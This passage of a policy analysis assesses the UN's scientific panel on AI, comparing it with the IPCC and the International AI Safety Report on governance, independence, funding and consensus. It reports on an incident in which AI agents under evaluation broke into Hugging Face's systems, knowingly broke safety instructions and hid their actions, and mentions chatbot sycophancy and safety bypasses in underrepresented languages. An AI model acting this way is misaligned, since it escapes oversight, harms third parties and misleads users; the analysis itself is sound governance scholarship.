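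Much of the report is about who controls AI, a subject that the Safety Report covers less. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. By one UN estimate, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. The members therefore defined the "AI divide" as unequal capacity to shape AI as well as unequal access to it. A country that relies on foreign models may gain useful tools but lose practical control over their safeguards and their fit with local needs.

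Evidence from health care and employment suggests that AI's effects depend heavily on local institutions. AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and this prevented blindness because an existing care network could treat those who needed it. American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI saw a relative fall in employment of about 15%, whereas Danish data showed almost no effect. The members took this as a sign that the same technology has different effects in different institutions. The studies may also differ in which workers they cover and how they measure exposure, so they don't prove that institutions explain the gap.

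The report also covers harms that Bengio and colleagues dropped from the 2026 Safety Report, including discrimination, loss of privacy and environmental damage. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The members also linked sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter users, to severe mental health crises and some deaths.

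### Gaps, recommendations and criticism

The members said several of these subjects lack good evidence. Nobody measures AI's use of energy, water and minerals in a standard way across its life cycle, and researchers know little about the full effects of its supply chain. Research on AI's impact comes mostly from rich, English-speaking countries. The members listed dozens of governance measures already in use but found little evidence about how well they work. They also could not say how individual chatbot conversations add up to effects on society, such as weaker trust in shared facts.

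This last gap limits how governments can use the report. The report has strong evidence that capabilities are rising but much less on which policies reduce the harm, which is what ministers most need to know when choosing between them. The members argued that better tests, research into models' inner workings and monitoring after release could ease the evidence dilemma.

At the launch, a journalist asked why the members had not recommended an international body to analyse models before their release. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the work "very politicized" and damage the panel's ability to provide evidence, according to UN Transcripts. However, the report comes close to making recommendations in places, such as a passage on chatbots which states that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". Guterres, who was freer to speak, told governments "do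 not wait" (UN News, 2026).

In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticised the panel's members for defining AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who design and train them. Salvaggio argued that policies based on this definition could obscure who is accountable. The criticism is fair to the definition but less fair to the whole report, which names the companies and countries that dominate the industry and finds that decisions about training data and safeguards "sit inside private firms".

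Another critique, Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that panel members had not explained how they chose and ranked their topics. It also questioned why they stressed the weakness of largely untested governance frameworks instead of building on laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act.

### The two thematic briefs

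In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The UN Panel published its first thematic brief after the break-in, on 21 September.

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI. The system must have a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it to do so. All three were present in this incident, which took place in a real system outside the laboratory.

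The members concluded that the immediate lesson of this incident was that cybersecurity had been neglected. They were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Stopping this incident did not show that people could control more capable agents. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

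The brief came out within months of the incident, far faster than an annual report could have. However, Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the members released this one as an "advance unedited version" in time for world leaders' annual meeting in New York. Because a single incident can show that a failure is possible but not how common such failures are, the members compared it with wider research on agents.

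The second brief, on capacity-building, appeared in November. China had asked in February for the panel to treat this as a "core issue", and the G77 had pressed for it throughout the negotiations. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported the panel's finding that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. They can use existing systems, adapt open models or develop narrower ones for particular tasks. Data receives the least investment, although it can serve the most purposes.

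UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* adds that systems often perform much worse in underrepresented languages, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. Countries can find such problems with tests that native speakers help write.

The members also suggested that countries taking these routes could "sidestep many AI risks". They could avoid some, such as dependence on a foreign supplier, but choosing a different model for their own clinics wouldn't protect them from AI-assisted fraud or cyberattacks. The preliminary report had found the global South disproportionately vulnerable to such misuse.

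The UN Panel had issued no further briefs by early December. In July it had listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures as possible subjects. It has so far prioritized an urgent incident and a subject that developing countries asked for.

### The Global Dialogue and the plans for 2027

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss policy. Its agenda includes safe AI systems, capacity gaps, human rights, human oversight and open-source software, but it has no power to regulate. The UN Panel presents its annual report at the meeting.

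The first full meeting took place in Geneva on 6-7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Under the resolution, governments were to hear the panel's findings and share experience, and the co-chairs were to write a summary. Although Ressa had said at the report's launch that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", governments did not have to negotiate a joint text or commit to any measures.

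The UN plans to hold the second meeting in New York in May 2027. The UN Panel will present its first comprehensive report there (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The meeting's co-chairs must also hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. At that review, the Assembly may also decide the future of the panel and the Global Dialogue, and the panel will have published only one full report by then.

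Guterres went further on 23 November 2026, when he called on member states at a summit on AI safety in Barbados to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported.

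Guterres also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems. The UN Panel can't provide these, because its mandate doesn't cover testing models. Guterres won't be able to lead the negotiations himself, because he leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That is about eleven months before his deadline.

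## Is the IPCC the right model for assessing AI?

The IPCC gives governments much more control than any body that assesses AI does. The table compares the IPCC with the Safety Report, the UN Panel and the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a body of scientists with no government members.

| | IPCC | Safety Report | UN Panel | IPIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | Governments and observer organisations nominate; an elected Bureau chooses | Governments nominate advisers; the writers work under a chair | UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | IPIE itself |
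| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair | The 40 members, by broad consensus | Its own scientists |
| How often it reports | Every five to seven years | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs | Reports on single subjects and a yearly expert survey |
| What it covers | Climate change, its effects and possible responses | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Threats to the information environment, including from AI |
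| Who pays | Mostly governments, through voluntary contributions | UK government | The UN's existing budget, three governments and a private fund | A Zurich charity, meant to be financially independent of technology firms and governments |

IPIE launched in May 2023 and has over 500 experts from 75 countries. Its founders decided against government members because they wanted people to trust it as an independent adviser. Its first scientific panel worked on global standards for auditing AI systems, and later panels studied AI's role in peacebuilding and economic inclusion. In 2025 it published an assessment of AI's impact on 50 elections.

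### Speed and review

The IPCC's pace would be too slow for AI. At the doubling rate the Safety Report found, the length of the tasks AI agents can complete would grow a thousandfold in six years. The UN Panel's first members will finish their terms in February 2029, according to Minkara, and the IPCC doesn't plan to complete the cycle it began in 2023 until late that year.

But the long cycle gives outsiders time to review drafts thoroughly, as Oweke points out. The UN Panel's first thematic brief, on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, shows how inconsistencies can remain without such review. The panel's members explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for behaviour and did not imply humanlike minds, but they also wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward in order to benefit other agents.

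In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that this attributes motives to software. They argued that an agent's written reasoning shows only which text was plausible given its training and input. That overcorrects, because researchers still disagree about how well such reasoning reflects what drives a model's behaviour. But outside reviewers would probably have noticed that the later wording did not fit the disclaimer.

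Tucker and colleagues also asked why the members had chosen this incident and treated it as a problem with AI agents, when it could be a familiar failure of security and corporate conduct. They wanted more emphasis on making companies pay for the harm they cause. The members had discussed civil liability but noted that it is hard to prove causation or define reasonable care for advanced AI.

One compromise is to publish early and review afterwards. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested that working groups release preliminary drafts, then produce final versions in consultation with a committee of experts. The UN Panel released its first brief as an "advance unedited version", so it could adopt this practice fairly easily.

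### Consensus among experts who disagree

AI researchers disagree most about the most extreme risks, and for those risks they have nothing comparable to the decades of shared measurements that climate scientists can draw on.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain why AI risk is hard to model by comparing it with nuclear risk. A 1975 American study estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by breaking it into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining them. This works when engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. General-purpose AI, however, operates in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error, so experts dispute both which disaster scenarios to model and what numbers to use. The EU's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods, but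 Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what these are.

Disagreement among experts about AI doesn't rule out an IPCC-style assessment, because a panel can report disagreement as well as consensus. IPCC authors try to reach agreement through discussion, without voting, and report the disagreement if they can't. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, before scientists could confidently attribute the warming they had observed to human activity.

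The UN Panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, but it has done so unevenly. Its preliminary report smoothed over differences to present a "broad consensus", according to *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). The panel was more open in its brief on the Hugging Face incident, where members wrote that some experts consider human extinction plausible, others think it highly unlikely, and nobody has a reliable estimate. This is accurate, but a minister can't learn from it why the experts disagree or what evidence might change their minds. The Safety Report at least gave separate forecasts from AI specialists and generalists, so readers can see how far apart the two groups are.

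In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University proposes giving the job of building consensus to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference. Bommasani separates three tasks: producing evidence, synthesising it, and agreeing on what it means. Bommasani called the Safety Report the best synthesis available, but thought its writers, who already needed many months to produce it, should not also take on the third task. When Bommasani wrote the paper, before the UN created its panel, no established process existed for reaching agreement.

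NeurIPS had over 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024, and others could join discussions through the website the conference already uses for peer review. Bommasani recommended starting with pilots based on the IPCC's methods, which would leave room for debate and uncertainty. The conference's prestige would help persuade policymakers that the results represented the field.

The plan's main weakness is that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI industry funding and many company researchers attend. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers could manage this. Those rules keep reviewers away from their colleagues' papers, which helps little when much of the field has a stake in the same policy. NeurIPS is also better suited to judging whether a technical safeguard works than how AI affects employment or children.

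### Should governments approve the text?

Governments that have approved the summary line by line can't easily dismiss it later. Bommasani notes that IPCC reports have been closely tied to climate agreements, including the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. That is a better record of influence than any AI assessment has, though it doesn't prove that line-by-line approval made the difference.

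Approval also lets governments block or dilute findings. Oweke says approval has become harder at the IPCC as climate change has become more politicised. Tucker and colleagues consider approval the most serious problem for the IPCC's independence.

The problem could be worse for AI because governments' positions are less settled. At the 2023 summit in Britain, US Vice President Kamala Harris promised to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". At the 2025 summit in Paris, Harris's successor, J.D. Vance, said "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". The United States later voted against the UN Panel's appointments. If the panel had needed every government's consent, American delegates could have delayed its first report.

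A body can have some influence on governments without their approval. For example, IPIE helped found a group of states, led by Brazil, that works on false information about climate change, though those states already wanted to act on the subject.

Morse and colleagues, writing from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, tried to give governments a role without giving any one of them a veto. Their proposal responded to the UN's first draft resolution and had three parts:

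- **A council of 40 states.** The General Assembly would elect it for three-year terms, with seats for each region and a norm of including the leading AI countries. It would approve the experts and the annual report.
- **A committee of 15 to 20 experts.** Members could have no current ties to industry or government. They would write the annual report and include all credible positions on an issue.
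- **Four working groups.** These would cover capabilities and risks, effects on the economy and society, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each would report every six months.

The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it, and any state could record its dissent in a footnote. The council would seek consensus on the final report but could approve it by a two-thirds vote. Morse and colleagues took the idea partly from the bodies that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy, which have councils of 36 and 35 states. They argued that governments' support would make a report more visible and more likely to affect policy.

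Under the Oxford proposal, a state such as the United States could put its objections in a footnote but could not stop publication. However, 27 of the 40 states could rewrite a finding they disliked, even if the experts objected. IPCC delegates can't do that, because the scientists have to ensure that changes are consistent with the underlying report. Requiring the experts' consent to each change would prevent such rewrites but add some delay.

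UN negotiators rejected even a weaker plenary of states. That was probably the right choice, because the panel is new and the country with most of the leading AI developers opposes it. But it means that no government has committed itself to the findings.

### Evidence that companies hold

AI companies control much of the evidence about their own models, whereas oil companies do not control the world's temperature records. AI companies decide which outsiders can test a system before its release and what to publish about how people use it.

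According to PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), no international body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and there is no arrangement for evaluating training runs. Companies and their host governments are instead settling the rules between themselves.

The UN Panel's members warned in their preliminary report that developers mostly test their own models. Tucker and colleagues point out that the members nevertheless relied heavily on evidence from developers, without explaining how they corrected for this. For example, according to flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, the section on dangerous cyber capabilities based its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model on two of the company's pages and a blog post from Mozilla, a partner in Anthropic's Glasswing security project. Mozilla may be well placed to judge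 whether the model works, but as a partner it is not a disinterested source.

Excluding company evidence would leave an assessment badly out of date. The Safety Report accepts work that has not been peer reviewed if its writers consider the work original, influential and open about its methods and limitations. A panel could also mark which findings depend on a developer's own tests. This would take little effort and show governments where independent evidence is missing.

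Better access to companies' information is harder to arrange. Morse and colleagues proposed an advisory council of companies that would meet the experts at least three times a year, reasoning that firms share more when the exchange is regular. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, noted in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity learned to manage serious risks partly through incident reporting. Incident reports would give assessors evidence that companies might not volunteer, but only governments can make reporting compulsory.

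### How independent is the UN Panel?

Oweke counted four members of the UN Panel whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. They are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*. None of the 40 members lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic. Other members, such as Román Orús, a co-founder of Multiverse Computing, have commercial ties outside the United States.

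Four members from industry can't control a panel of 40, and they know things about AI development that academics may not. But because the panel works by broad consensus, the other members have a reason to accommodate them if they object. The European Union (2025) set a stricter standard, under which experts on the scientific panel supporting its AI Act should be independent of any AI provider. Morse and colleagues proposed keeping industry employees off the main committee but allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group.

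The panel's funding raises similar questions. Governments asked Guterres to support the panel from existing resources when the UN was short of money. When a journalist asked how a system with no money could do that, Guterres replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", according to the United Nations.

The preliminary report named four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which is linked to eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Tucker and colleagues noted that the report gave no amounts or conditions and included no declarations of members' interests, but said these omissions were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. Virginia Dignum, one of Tucker's co-authors, had served on HLAB, which recommended creating the panel.

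In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. Ahmed reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Part of this has separate support. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. No other outlet seems to have confirmed or rebutted the wider allegation. A conflict of interest also doesn't show that a donor changed any finding, and the panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident, published four days before the article, was hardly favourable to OpenAI.

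The secretariat's location is a further concern. Governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, and asked for support from across the UN system instead. According to Tucker and colleagues, the secretariat nevertheless sits within that office, which has its own policy mandate. This is practical because the office had already worked with HLAB, but it puts a part of the UN with its own interests close to the experts.

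Governments also left the panel's rules of procedure to its own bureau, which consists of the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. Oweke points out that the bureau must both write the rules and administer them. At the IPCC, member states decide such rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest. On the UN Panel, the same few people may have to define a conflict of interest and then judge whether they or their colleagues have one.

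Copying the IPCC would only partly solve the problem of conflicts of interest. IPCC authors disclose their interests confidentially to a standing committee, while the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues want the UN Panel to publish declarations as the agency does, and to have a committee that can exclude members from decisions. They see these two steps, pooled funding, and a firewall between the experts and the panel's own secretariat as matters for member states and the UN Secretariat. The panel could act alone on their other proposals, such as publishing how it assesses evidence and settles disagreements.

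### One body or two

A single panel could give governments one authoritative account of AI and save experts from writing two similar reports. In a 2024 Carnegie paper, Pouget and colleagues instead favoured a separate, quicker report on the risks of advanced AI, written every year by independent scientists. The UN's own report would deeply involve its member states, which would make it slower but more widely accepted. The two groups would work separately but share information.

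The two bodies that now exist are more alike than the Carnegie plan proposed. Both report every year, both leave the text to experts, and Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Neither has the deep government involvement that was supposed to distinguish the UN's report.

Bengio's double role makes coordination easier, but it also makes agreement between the two reports weaker confirmation than if different people led them. Balaraman Ravindran, a member of the UN Panel, was also India's representative on the advisory panel listed in the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members*.

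Tucker and colleagues object that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk in the UN Panel's preliminary report matches the research interests of some of the panel's leading members, while harms from existing systems are covered in less depth. They do not doubt the leading members' integrity. The criticism is somewhat overstated, because the report also covers discrimination, deepfakes and the concentration of computing power. But the Safety Report dropped bias and privacy partly because its writers expected the UN Panel to cover them. If the panel also concentrates on frontier risks, neither body will assess bias and privacy in depth.

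The case for two bodies is strongest if the UN Panel focuses more on subjects that the Safety Report leaves out. Agreement between the two would also be more informative if someone other than Bengio led one of them.
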